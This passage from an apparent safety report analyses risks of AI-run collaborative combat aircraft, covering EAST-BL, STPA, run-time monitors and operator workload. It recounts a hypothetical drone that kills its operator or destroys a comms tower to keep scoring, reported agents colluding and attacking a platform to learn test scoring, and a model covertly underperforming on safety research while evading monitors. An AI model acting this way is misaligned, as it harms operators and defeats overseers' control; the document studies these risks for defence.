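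All the equipment could work while the node that fails is the value "no attacks on friendly or civil aircraft". In this case, the jet correctly identifies an airliner on a converging course, treats it as a danger to the tanker and asks for permission to attack. Checking a list of parts would not reveal this problem, because no part has failed and the jet is serving its purpose. The pilot can still refuse, but may be relying on the jet's own description of the target. Such failures fit the 2022 conclusion that the worst risks come from an AI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values.

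### Breaking the links

The method added in 2024 treats accidents differently, as failures by people or equipment to pass on information that others needed. Stanton and Harvey introduced it in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* as an alternative to listing the errors people might make. One of their examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left harbour in 1987 and capsized because the bridge crew did not know the bow doors were open. Another is the Kegworth air crash of 1989, in which the pilots shut down the wrong engine after the instruments failed to make clear which one was on fire.

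Analysts first draw three networks using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) framework. The task network shows the jobs that people and machines do and how those jobs depend on one another. The social network shows which people, machines and organisations communicate with one another. The information network shows the information these agents need. Combining the networks shows what information should travel along each link between tasks or between agents.

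They then break those links one at a time, which gives the method its name, EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL). For each piece of information on a broken link, they write down what could go wrong if it did not arrive and how to prevent that. They leave the information network intact because they reason that information fails to arrive only when a person, machine or task fails to pass it on.

Stanton and Harvey tried this on Royal Navy training in which Hawk jets imitate sea-skimming missiles so that ships' crews can practise against them. The Hawk had no radar altimeter to measure its height above the water exactly, and a Hawk struck the sea in 2000. The Navy raised the minimum height, then raised it again after less experienced pilots joined. The analysts drew ten tasks and seven agents, including the sea, because pilots take information from it. They identified 137 possible risks by breaking 31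 links.

The most useful finding was that one group's safety measure had increased another group's risk. Raising the minimum height protected the pilots, but a Hawk flying higher no longer resembled a sea-skimming missile, so the ships' crews trained less realistically and would face more danger in a real attack. An assessment limited to the jet would have shown only the benefit to the pilots.

The next table is again an invented illustration, this time for a CCA that takes its tasks from a fighter pilot.

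| From | To | Information that does not arrive | What could follow | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pilot | The route it is about to fly | The jet cuts a corner and the pilot cannot warn anyone | Show the planned route as well as the position |
| Airspace controller | Pilot | A friendly flight has entered the area | The pilot approves an attack on a group that includes it | Keep the warning on the display until the pilot acknowledges it |
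| Pilot | Agent | The pilot has withdrawn approval | The agent continues the attack | Make approvals expire quickly |
| Pilot | Software company | The jet turned unexpectedly on the last sortie | Engineers leave the fault in the next version | Send a short report after every flight |
| Software company | Pilot | The new version turns earlier than the old one | The pilot expects the old behaviour | Hold a briefing and a simulator session before the first flight |

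The last two rows involve engineers who may never see a mission, so the method suits an aircraft whose agent changes often. The safeguards also have drawbacks, as the Hawk's higher minimum did. For example, two of them give the pilot more to read in flight.

### Five kinds of risk

Salmon and colleagues sorted the risks of their imagined aircraft into five categories. The examples here are invented and all concern a jet run by general AI that patrols ahead of a group of crewed fighters.

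Sub-optimal performance means the AI does its job badly. The jet might mistake heavy rain for empty sky and miss an enemy aircraft behind it. Salmon and colleagues judged that existing defence design processes could manage most risks of this kind. Those processes suit faults that testers can measure. In British military aviation, for example, officials grade each risk by how severe the harm would be and how often it is likely to happen, and reduce it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Testers can fly a target through rain a hundred times and count the misses, which helps officials estimate how often the AI will fail.

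Goal alignment risks arise when the AI, in pursuing its goal, sacrifices something that its designers or commanders left out. If ordered to keep enemy fighters from finding the group, the jet might jam every radar within range, including the one guiding a damaged friendly aircraft to a runway. It would have followed the order, and might receive an excellent performance score. Officials would struggle to grade this risk by frequency because they cannot count occurrences of a solution that nobody has thought of.

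Super-intelligence risks come from an AI that is more capable than the people supervising it. For example, the jet might propose a patrol too complicated for its operators to judge whether it is safe. If they approved it because earlier proposals had worked, the human oversight would be only a formality.

"Over-control" can describe two opposite problems. People may restrict the AI so tightly that it cannot do its job, as when the jet must get permission for every turn and an enemy shoots it down while it waits. Or the AI may take over decisions that belong to people, such as by redirecting other aircraft without asking the mission commander. Loosening the limits would help with the first problem but worsen the second, so commanders would need to know which one they had.

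Enfeeblement means that people lose skills because they rely on the AI. If the jet's AI plans every patrol for several years, a squadron may have nobody left who can plan one by hand when the software fails. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can affect a skilled pilot on the first day of using the system.

According to Salmon and colleagues, goal alignment and super-intelligence risks were new to conventional safety management. They also included over-control and enfeeblement among the risks that still need work on controls, though they did not describe these two as new. Older automation has already weakened people's skills.

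### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known example of a misaligned combat drone is hypothetical. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone with orders to find and destroy air-defence missile sites. A human operator had to approve each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. When its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, it instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

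Hamilton soon withdrew the account. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* reports that he told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates how a goal can go wrong, but it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

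The fault in the story lies in the scoring. The drone gains points for every site it destroys, with or without permission, so it can score more by preventing the operator from refusing. A penalty for killing the operator rules out one way of doing this but leaves the incentive in place, so the drone attacks the tower instead. A better rule would award no points for an attack without permission, so the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. However, it might learn to obtain permission more often, perhaps by presenting doubtful targets as certain, which a pilot would find much harder to notice than an attack on a tower.

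The War Zone asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for instance with geographic limits. That would be a sensible safeguard, but somebody would still have to think of including the tower. A practical reason to doubt the story as Hamilton first told it is that an agent trained in simulation can learn only from what the simulation contains. To learn that destroying the tower stops orders, the agent would need a simulation in which it could attack the tower and in which orders stopped arriving once the tower was destroyed.

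Since then, real AI agents have misbehaved in related ways. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Goal alignment failures are therefore no longer hypothetical, and people already have trouble supervising some capable models. These findings do not carry over directly to flight software that only turns sensor readings into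 headings and speeds, because the agents involved were language models that could write messages and run commands on computers. They would matter more for a CCA whose mission software included a general language model.

### Three places for controls, and what the six layers can do

Salmon and colleagues proposed controls on the developers of the AI, inside the AI, and in the wider system around it. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes a three-year project by members of the same group, gives examples. Controls on developers are meant to ensure that they build safe systems. Controls inside the AI include common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules. Controls in the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, standard operating procedures, monitoring and maintenance. The project aimed to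 design and test all three kinds.

Requiring a CCA's agent to be retested after each software change is a control on the company that writes the software. A weapon lock that opens only with a pilot's coded approval works inside the aircraft but outside the agent's decisions. The squadron's training and monitoring are part of the system around the aircraft. Some controls need to appear in more than one place. Rules of engagement, for instance, are both orders to the pilot and limits in the software, and planners have to keep the two versions consistent.

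Most of the six layers described earlier belong to the system around the AI. The table below matches them to the five risks. The matching is based on reasoning, and nobody has tested it with a real squadron.

| Risk | Layers likely to help most | Where a layer has little purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | Independent review, operator training, fallback | Rules of engagement cannot improve a poor sensor |
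| Goal alignment | Rules of engagement turned into firm limits; independent review that looks for unexpected solutions | Operator training helps little if the agent always behaves well in practice sessions |
| Super-intelligence | Command and authority, used before take-off to refuse or restrict the aircraft | Monitoring fails when the person watching cannot follow the AI's plan |
| Over-control | Command and authority that clearly divides decisions between people and the AI | More monitoring and approval steps make an overly restricted jet slower still |
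| Enfeeblement | Operator training without the AI; independent checks of people's skills | Monitoring the aircraft reveals nothing while the aircraft performs well |

Goal alignment problems usually begin long before a mission, when developers choose what to reward, and a squadron cannot easily correct them. A pilot might notice the jet jamming a friendly airfield and order it to stop, but the agent would still have the same goal on the next sortie. The pilot's report therefore has to reach the developers, and an outside tester has to check that the new version has not found another way to do the same thing. Firm limits also help because they work even if nobody understands the agent's goal. For example, a jet that cannot transmit on an airfield's radar frequencies cannot jam that radar.

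The layers offer the least protection against super-intelligence, because nearly all of them depend at some point on a person who can tell a good decision from a bad one. Even fallback, which uses a fixed route home that needs no judgement in flight, depends on somebody deciding when to trigger it. If the AI can influence that decision through the information it sends, the route may never be used. The main protection left is for senior people to decide not to field such an aircraft, or to give it only tasks whose results they can check by simpler means.

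Enfeeblement weakens the other layers without any visible failure. A squadron that can no longer plan a patrol has lost part of its fallback, and a pilot who has never flown a task without the agent is a poor judge of how the agent does it. Air forces can measure enfeeblement directly by switching the agent off in an exercise and seeing whether people can still do the work, though this takes time away from learning to use the agent well.

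### How much analysts' judgement can establish

Both methods depend on what a group of experts can think of. A related study by the same eight researchers, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), shows in detail how they apply EAST-BL. They imagined an AGI named MILTON that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The date reflected forecasts for general AI published by 2016, and many forecasts have since moved much earlier.

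The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops, and six of them drew most of the networks in person over two days. One analyst then broke the links and recorded the consequences, and a second reviewed them. The team settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 363 risks, most of them to road safety and efficiency. For example, if crash data does not reach vehicle manufacturers, they cannot use it to build safer cars. In 21 cases, MILTON could escape human control, for instance because it did not share its plans with its human supervisors.

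Nobody outside the team checked the list. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had no experts to consult because nobody is building a system like MILTON. A group studying a CCA today would have less reason to skip this check, because pilots, maintainers and engineers already work with the prototypes. Stanton and Harvey did consult someone with direct experience of the Hawk training, who said that pilots differed in what they considered worth reporting as a risk or near miss. This fitted the analysts' concern about reports not reaching senior officers and gave the method some support, though it was only one person's recollection.

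The number of risks is also a poor measure of danger. Each entry combines a link with a piece of information, so analysts who divided "traffic status" into speed, density and delays would find more risks on the same roads. Although the 21 cases of lost control make up about 6% of the list, the chance of losing control could be higher or lower. In the level-crossing study, Salmon and colleagues rated the probability of each failure as low, medium or high, but the ratings were one analyst's opinion. The researchers recommended testing their predictions against real events. The Kerang crash was not such a test, because it happened before they made the predictions.

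Some findings also follow from the assumptions analysts make about the imagined machine. If they assume that an AI can improve itself and form its own aims, they will find that it might improve itself beyond control and pursue those aims. In one entry for MILTON, the analysts wrote that if the system did not receive its objectives, it might choose its own and remove itself from its operators' control. A more ordinary machine would probably stop or report an error. The broken link shows where an instruction could go missing, but the analysts' prediction that the system might rebel comes from earlier writing about AGI, including the theory that very capable agents would tend to resist being switched off.

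In their 2024 study, Salmon and colleagues gave good reasons to think that safeguards inside the AI would not be enough, since an AI can cause harm by pursuing its goals perfectly and people may lose their skills even when the software has no faults. But they did not test the controls they called for. An analysis of an imagined aircraft cannot show that a particular manual, training course or review board would prevent an accident, or how much it would reduce the risk.

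These methods are more useful for finding questions than for answering them. A squadron could draw its own networks in a few days and ask who would learn of a software change, and how. If nobody can name the person who tells the pilots, the squadron has found a gap it can close before the next flight, without estimating any probabilities. Testers could try the entries that worry pilots most in a simulator. Any that never cause trouble could move down the list, and the trials would start to provide the failure rates the analysts lacked.

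Breaking one link at a time leaves out some of the most likely events in war. Jamming could cut the pilot off from both the agent and the airspace controller at once, and the combined effect may be worse than the effects listed separately. Stanton and Harvey recommended studying several breaks together. The road study also left out cyberattacks and any contact between people that did not involve MILTON, such as a conversation between a driver and the police. On a combat mission, pilots and controllers may discover that the AI is wrong by talking to each other.

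A broken link also represents only information that never arrives, but a message that is late, or false and convincing, can do as much harm. If an agent wrongly reports a friendly jet as hostile, the link between agent and pilot is working normally, and the pilot has more reason to shoot than if the screen were blank. Analysts can look for some of these cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers commands that people or machines fail to give, give wrongly or give at the wrong time.

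## Tracing unsafe commands through the chain of control

A command can cause harm even when it arrives on time and is obeyed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a naval pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Designers had programmed the aircraft to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. Although no part of the aircraft had failed, the software fired a live missile because an antenna stood between the dummy and the target.

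System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such accidents before they happen. It builds on Leveson's theory that accidents come from poor control. STPA starts from the commands that people and machines give one another, whereas WDA-BN and EAST-BL break a system's nodes or links on paper.

### From losses to causes

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. People can control hazards more fully than losses. For example, the staff of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not whether the wind carries that material to a town. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint. If the hazard is that two aircraft fly too close together,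 the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller uses feedback to update its model of what it controls. A downward arrow means that someone can send a command, not that anyone will obey it. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a problem, such as a person who receives none of the information needed to perform their duty.

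Analysts then check each command for unsafe control actions. A command can cause a hazard in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) states that a full description must include the controller, the command, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters because "abort the landing" is a sensible command with full tanks but a dangerous one with empty tanks.

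Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft is landing itself. The software aborts the landing, even though fuel is too low to do so safely, because it has estimated from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude that the crosswind is too strong. The remote operator's display does not show this estimate, and ground staff have reported that the wind is fine. The operator therefore expects the aircraft to land and asks it to try again, but it aborts again. By the time the operator orders a forced landing, it may be too late. As with the USS Vincennes, blaming the operator would not fix the display.

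### A monitor that overrides the agent

Engineers often manage the hazards of an AI agent with run-time assurance, in which a simpler, separately checked monitor overrides complex software when it nears a safety limit. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples or practice, so engineers cannot check it line by line as they would ordinary code, but they can check a small monitor. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems.

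The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose that a wingman must stay at least 500 feet from its leader. At exactly 500 feet it obeys the rule, but if it is closing fast, no command can prevent it from breaking the rule a moment later. For two aircraft in a straight line, a simplified version of the limit is

*d* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ *m*

where *d* is the distance between them, *v* the speed at which the wingman is closing, *a* its strongest deceleration and *m* the minimum distance. At a closing speed of 100 feet per second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared, the wingman needs 500 feet to stop closing. The monitor must therefore step in at 1,000 feet.

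Designers can make the monitor step in abruptly or gently. A switching monitor hands control to a fixed manoeuvre, such as rolling level and climbing. A filtering monitor computes the safe command closest to the agent's command and sends that instead. If the agent commands a hard left turn that would cross a boundary, a filter might allow a gentler one.

A monitor's protection depends on numbers that people chose. If a wingman loaded with missiles can decelerate at only 8 feet per second squared, it needs 625 feet to stop closing on its leader. A monitor that steps in at 1,000 feet would let it come within 375 feet of the leader, even when working as designed. A monitor also cannot detect whether planners drew a boundary in the right place, or whether the aircraft inside that boundary is attacking the right target.

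The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System had to consider how pilots would behave as well as how the jet would fly. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. By 2023, according to Hobbs and Li, it had saved 13 pilots. The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, so the system acts later than a human pilot would. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to do so.

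### The Have Leash analysis

In 2022 a team led from the Air Force Research Laboratory published an STPA of a neural-network pilot with run-time assurance, which they describe as the first of its kind (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). They studied a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. A monitor would filter the network's commands to keep the wingman clear of the leader and inside a geofence, a boundary set in software. The wingman would be the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, or a Learjet, with people aboard.

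The team listed five kinds of accident: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to meet the mission's goals. It traced these to six hazards. Four concern flying: getting too close to another aircraft or the terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring violently enough to hurt the pilot or the airframe. The other two, losing the recorded data and failing to carry out the planned test, are included because they mean another flight, which exposes the crew to further risk.

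Several people oversee the neural network in the control structure. A test conductor on the ground supervises the mission and can speak to the pilots. A test pilot or engineer in the wingman selects each test and switches the network on and off. A safety pilot in the same aircraft watches the leader and can take control at any moment. The ground station, the leader and the wingman can each stop the test, and the safety pilot has the final say on flight safety. The aircraft also carries an older system that returns control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed and angle. On the X-62A, this system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current.

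Many of the recommendations concern how people use the monitor. The crew might need to change the geofence in flight if range conditions change. If they drew the new boundary too close to the aircraft, the monitor would have no room to turn the aircraft away. Hobbs and colleagues therefore wanted the crew's interface to check each new boundary before passing it on, and assumed the crew would change it only while the safety pilot was flying. They also asked designers to make the units obvious and to warn a crew member who tries to switch the monitor back on when the aircraft has already broken a limit. The crew should review the limits before every test, because a safety pilot who does not know them may take over too early and waste the flight.

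By design, the monitor did not cover the turbulent air behind the leader (its jet wash) or loss of visual contact between the aircraft. The safety pilot had to know this and judge when to step in. The safety pilot also had to handle a faulty sensor, a failed monitor and unexpected traffic. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly had warned safety engineers against using "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as the solution to every hazard. They argued that a person who serves as a safety device needs evidence of reliability like any other device.

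Relying on a safety pilot was reasonable for a test by day, in clear weather, with two aircraft and no enemy. A CCA in combat has no safety pilot aboard, so each task that Have Leash gave that person must be reassigned. A fighter pilot miles away can take over some of them, but cannot feel the aircraft shake or check its instruments against the view outside. Where no person can do the job, the requirement is often just to follow "a contingency plan". The analysts acknowledged that writing those plans was a substantial task.

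### From paper to flight

Researchers have since tested parts of the design. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, set out an assurance argument addressing the US military's airworthiness criteria. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a monitor supervised a neural network flying a model of the X-62A.

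*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then tested a related monitor, Guardrails, on the real aircraft. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. Guardrails passes the pilot's command through unchanged when the aircraft is far from a limit, and mixes in more of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft gets closer. It kept the aircraft within every limit. Its safety guarantee depends on a model of how the aircraft moves, the limits and a backup manoeuvre that leads to safety, all of which engineers must supply beforehand. The flights tested a human's commands rather than a neural network's, and the limits did not include keeping clear of another aircraft.

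STPA has also been applied to a real flight test. Bowers, of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of MIT, used it before machine-learning agents first flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, in July 2023. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the aircraft's safeguards and the people running the test could handle whatever it did.

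The safeguards had gaps. Software on the aircraft limited the size of each command from the agent, but did not block swings that grew with each correction or dangerous combinations of commands. Another safeguard switched the agent off at set limits of height and speed. Testers could not easily change those limits, so they could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft to the real ones. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display sometimes showed "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

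The confusing display matters most for a squadron. A remote pilot who wrongly thinks the agent is flying may leave the aircraft without a controller, while one who wrongly thinks it isn't may give commands that conflict with the agent's. Bowers and Thomas recommended a clear indication of the agent's status. The team could cover some gaps with extra test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas called this heavy-handed and advised doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

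### "Authorise weapon release"

The same steps work for a decision that has little to do with flying. In an invented example, an F-22 pilot directs an armed CCA that guards a formation of crewed jets. The command is "authorise weapon release". One hazard is that the CCA fires at an aircraft its commanders do not want to attack, and another is that a hostile aircraft gets within firing range of the formation unopposed. Analysts list both so that they do not prevent the first hazard by banning all firing, which would allow the second.

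The rules of engagement and a mission commander are above the pilot in the control structure, and the CCA is below. The pilot receives target reports from the CCA, position reports from friendly jets over a data link, and advice from an airspace controller by radio.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A hostile fighter closes on the formation and the rules permit a shot, but the pilot does not authorise one | An unopposed attack |
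| Given in the wrong circumstances | The pilot authorises a shot at a radar contact that is a friendly jet | An attack on the wrong aircraft |
| Wrong time or order | The pilot authorises a shot before the controller has answered a question about friendly traffic | An attack on the wrong aircraft |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval remains valid after a friendly jet has moved close to the target | An attack on the wrong aircraft |

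The last row applies because an approval can remain valid for a set time, such as the 60 seconds in the tanker example, and that duration is then part of the command.

The shot at a friendly jet can be traced back to a possible cause. An F-35 is flying home towards the formation, and the F-22 pilot's tablet shows it as a friendly symbol. Jamming then stops the F-35's position reports, and the tablet leaves the symbol where it was. Forty seconds later, at 480 knots, the F-35 is more than five nautical miles from its symbol. The CCA's radar detects the F-35 there, but the jamming also garbles the F-35's reply to the coded radio query, so the CCA reports an unidentified aircraft. The pilot sees a friendly jet in one place and an unknown one five miles away, takes them for two aircraft, and authorises the shot.

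The radar gave the aircraft's position correctly, and the tablet displayed the last report it had received. The pilot's decision made sense given the information available. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar weakness in the position reports that pass from leader to wingman. Without a correct timestamp, the receiving aircraft cannot determine whether a report is current. They wanted both aircraft to check reports for implausible values, and the wingman to alert people when it cannot determine the leader's position.

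For the F-35, an interface constraint could require the tablet to show the age of each friendly position and the area the aircraft may have reached since. The simplest way to show this area is a circle whose radius is the aircraft's speed multiplied by the age of the report. At 480 knots, the radius is 1.3 nautical miles after 10 seconds and 5.3 after 40. The unknown contact now lies inside the F-35's circle, so the pilot can see that the two may be the same aircraft.

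A procedural constraint would bar the pilot from authorising a shot at a contact inside such a circle until the controller or the friendly flight has confirmed by voice where the friendly jet is. In training, instructors could freeze friendly positions in the simulator without warning. They should mix these cases with enemy attacks in which waiting is the wrong choice, or pilots may learn to refuse by default.

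Each remedy then has to be checked against the table. After two minutes of jamming, the circle has a radius of 16 nautical miles and may cover most of the fight. The pilot would have to check every contact by radio, which the enemy may also be jamming, and a hostile fighter could reach the formation in the meantime. A better display does not solve this problem, so commanders have to decide before the flight what the pilot may do when nobody can confirm where friendly jets are, for example whether to fire only at aircraft that are already attacking.

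A correct approval can also lead to an unsafe shot. If the CCA is allowed to pass the shot to another CCA in a better position, this repeats the flaw in the dummy-missile test, where the pilot approved one weapon from one place and the software used another. A suitable constraint would require the display to name the firing aircraft and the weapon, and require a new approval for any substitution.

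In the example, one pilot gives one command, but in combat several people have overlapping authority. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT, extends STPA to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority within a team. Applying the extended method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together revealed causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. For weapon release, analysts would need to consider the case where an F-22 pilot hands a CCA to a colleague mid-attack and each believes the other is watching for friendly jets.

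### When the agent's advice is the problem

STPA focuses on commands, but a pilot's command often depends on a recommendation from the agent. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives a method for classifying what can go wrong in that exchange. Analysts draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side, mark each point where one passes something to the other, apply a general list of failures, adapt it to the job, and trace the causes and effects. The method treats the person and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds.

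It examines each exchange from the human side and the machine side. On the human side, analysts compare what designers intended with what users do, under the headings of use, misuse, abuse and disuse. On the machine side, they examine six properties. The invented examples in this table concern a list of targets that an agent recommends to a fighter pilot.

| Property | A failure in the target list |
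|---|---|
| Accuracy | It often labels friendly jets as hostile |
| Bias | Its mistakes cluster on one type of aircraft |
| Variability | The same radar data produces a different list each time |
| Stability | A tiny change in a track moves a target from last to first |
| Uncertainty | A guess and a firm identification look the same |
| Robustness | It fails suddenly when it meets an unfamiliar kind of jamming |

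Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical software that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the software (disuse) or accept its advice without understanding it (misuse). The delay may itself result from unfamiliar data or a landing order that keeps changing.

This would help a CCA team decide what to fix. If a pilot accepts a bad target from an unstable list, a steadier list would remove the problem, even though the pilot might seem to need more training. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept recommendations. Their example is an illustration, and they did not test whether using the categories helps analysts find more faults or prevent more accidents. Their list of failures is also open-ended, so a team would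 have to add its own cases, such as enemy deception.

### Loss of control, gradual and sudden

People can also lose control of an AI without any single bad command. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Four of their findings apply to aircraft, though much of their analysis does not, including the risk that the agent's own code gradually becomes the standard by which people judge it.

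A stop command can be unsafe because it arrives too late. The person in charge may recognise the danger but have to wait for permission, or the warning may sit in a queue. An air force would create the same delay if it gave a distant headquarters sole authority to halt a collaborative combat aircraft. Analysts can compare the time needed to notice the danger, decide and transmit the command with the time the aircraft needs to do harm.

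Safeguards can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues describe one group that sets permissions, monitoring thresholds and review rules for everyone. Under pressure to work faster, the group relaxes each of them slightly, for sensible reasons, until the same mistake can pass through all of them. Rasmussen similarly describes everyday work drifting towards the limits of safe operation. In a CCA unit, wartime demand for more sorties might create this pressure. Counting rule exceptions across the whole unit would reveal drift that individual reviews would miss.

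When a company replaces the AI model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly, while the monitors and the people watching it are still adjusted to the old version. A CCA squadron could face this every time it loads a new agent. The resulting constraint is that someone must confirm, before the first flight, that the limits in the monitor, the lost-link plan and the pilots' training still suit the new version.

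Carlucci and colleagues also compared the published safety plans of AI developers and found that the plans named someone who could expand an AI's use but nobody with equivalent authority to restrict it. Companies may assign that authority without publishing it. A squadron can still ask who could restrict an agent the same day if a pilot lost confidence in it halfway through a campaign.

### Requirements without probabilities

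STPA produces requirements and does not estimate how likely an accident is, a choice Leveson and Thomas defend. Older methods combine the failure rates of separate parts, which works for random failures such as a worn-out valve. A design error in software has no such rate, and neither does a pilot's misreading of a stale display, which depends on the display, the workload and the enemy. A precise figure for the likelihood of that misreading could give false confidence.

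Commanders still have to choose what to fix first, and the American military's safety standard grades risks by severity and probability. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a different ranking method, but its study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft still ended with 110 high-priority unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank theirs because they had no operating data. A CCA unit could collect some during exercises, for example by counting how often data on friendly positions goes out of date and how often pilots notice. Those figures could support a safety case, which an STPA alone cannot do.

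Leveson and Thomas also report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Finding more causes also does not guarantee fewer accidents.

The results depend on how accurately the diagram shows the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different structures from the same documents. Documents also describe how people are supposed to work. If the official diagram shows a controller passing friendly positions to the F-22 pilot, but on busy nights another pilot relays them informally, the analysts may miss the route that safety depends on. Bowers and Thomas recommend bringing operators, the test team and system experts together in person, and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis. A squadron whose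 agent changes every few weeks would have to repeat part of that work each time or rely on an outdated diagram.

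## Experiments with operators: workload, trust and checking

Researchers have studied how well people supervise autonomous aircraft by having pilots, cadets and members of the public direct simulated aircraft or judge advice from a machine. The experiments cover how many aircraft one person can supervise, whether people trust a machine more than its reliability warrants, and whether they notice when it is wrong.

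### How many aircraft per pilot

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey told a military simulation conference that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" and cannot do everything the Air Force needs of them in real time. CCAs will add to that load, because one person will receive data from many sensors and have to decide where to go and what to shoot. Trevithick reports that Cropsey thinks the technology will not be ready until that decision is largely intuitive, much as a phone is simple to use despite being complex inside.

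Pilots have flown with fewer uncrewed jets than the proposed three to eight per fighter. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes a training event in Florida at which an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As.

Researchers who study robots and drones use a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can manage, a number they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the idea in 2003, and Jacob Crandall and colleagues used this form in 2005:

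vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again. If a CCA can patrol by itself for 120 seconds, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to read its report and give it a new task, the pilot has time to deal with four others while it patrols. The estimate is therefore that one pilot can manage 120/30 + 1 = 5 CCAs.

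This assumes that the pilot is ready the moment a CCA needs attention. In a 2008 paper, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell also counted the time a drone waits while the operator is busy with another one, is working out what this one is doing, or has not noticed that it needs anything. In their simulation, including this waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. If each 30-second interaction in the CCA example comes with 30 seconds of waiting, the estimate becomes 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3, which moves it from the middle of the proposed range to the bottom.

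Combat breaks most of the formula's other assumptions. The formula assumes that vehicles need attention at different times, but three CCAs that detect the same enemy formation will all need a decision at once. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the third CCA waits a minute before the pilot turns to it. Neglect time also shrinks when the enemy appears. If a CCA needs a decision after 20 seconds instead of 120, the formula gives a limit of fewer than two aircraft per pilot.

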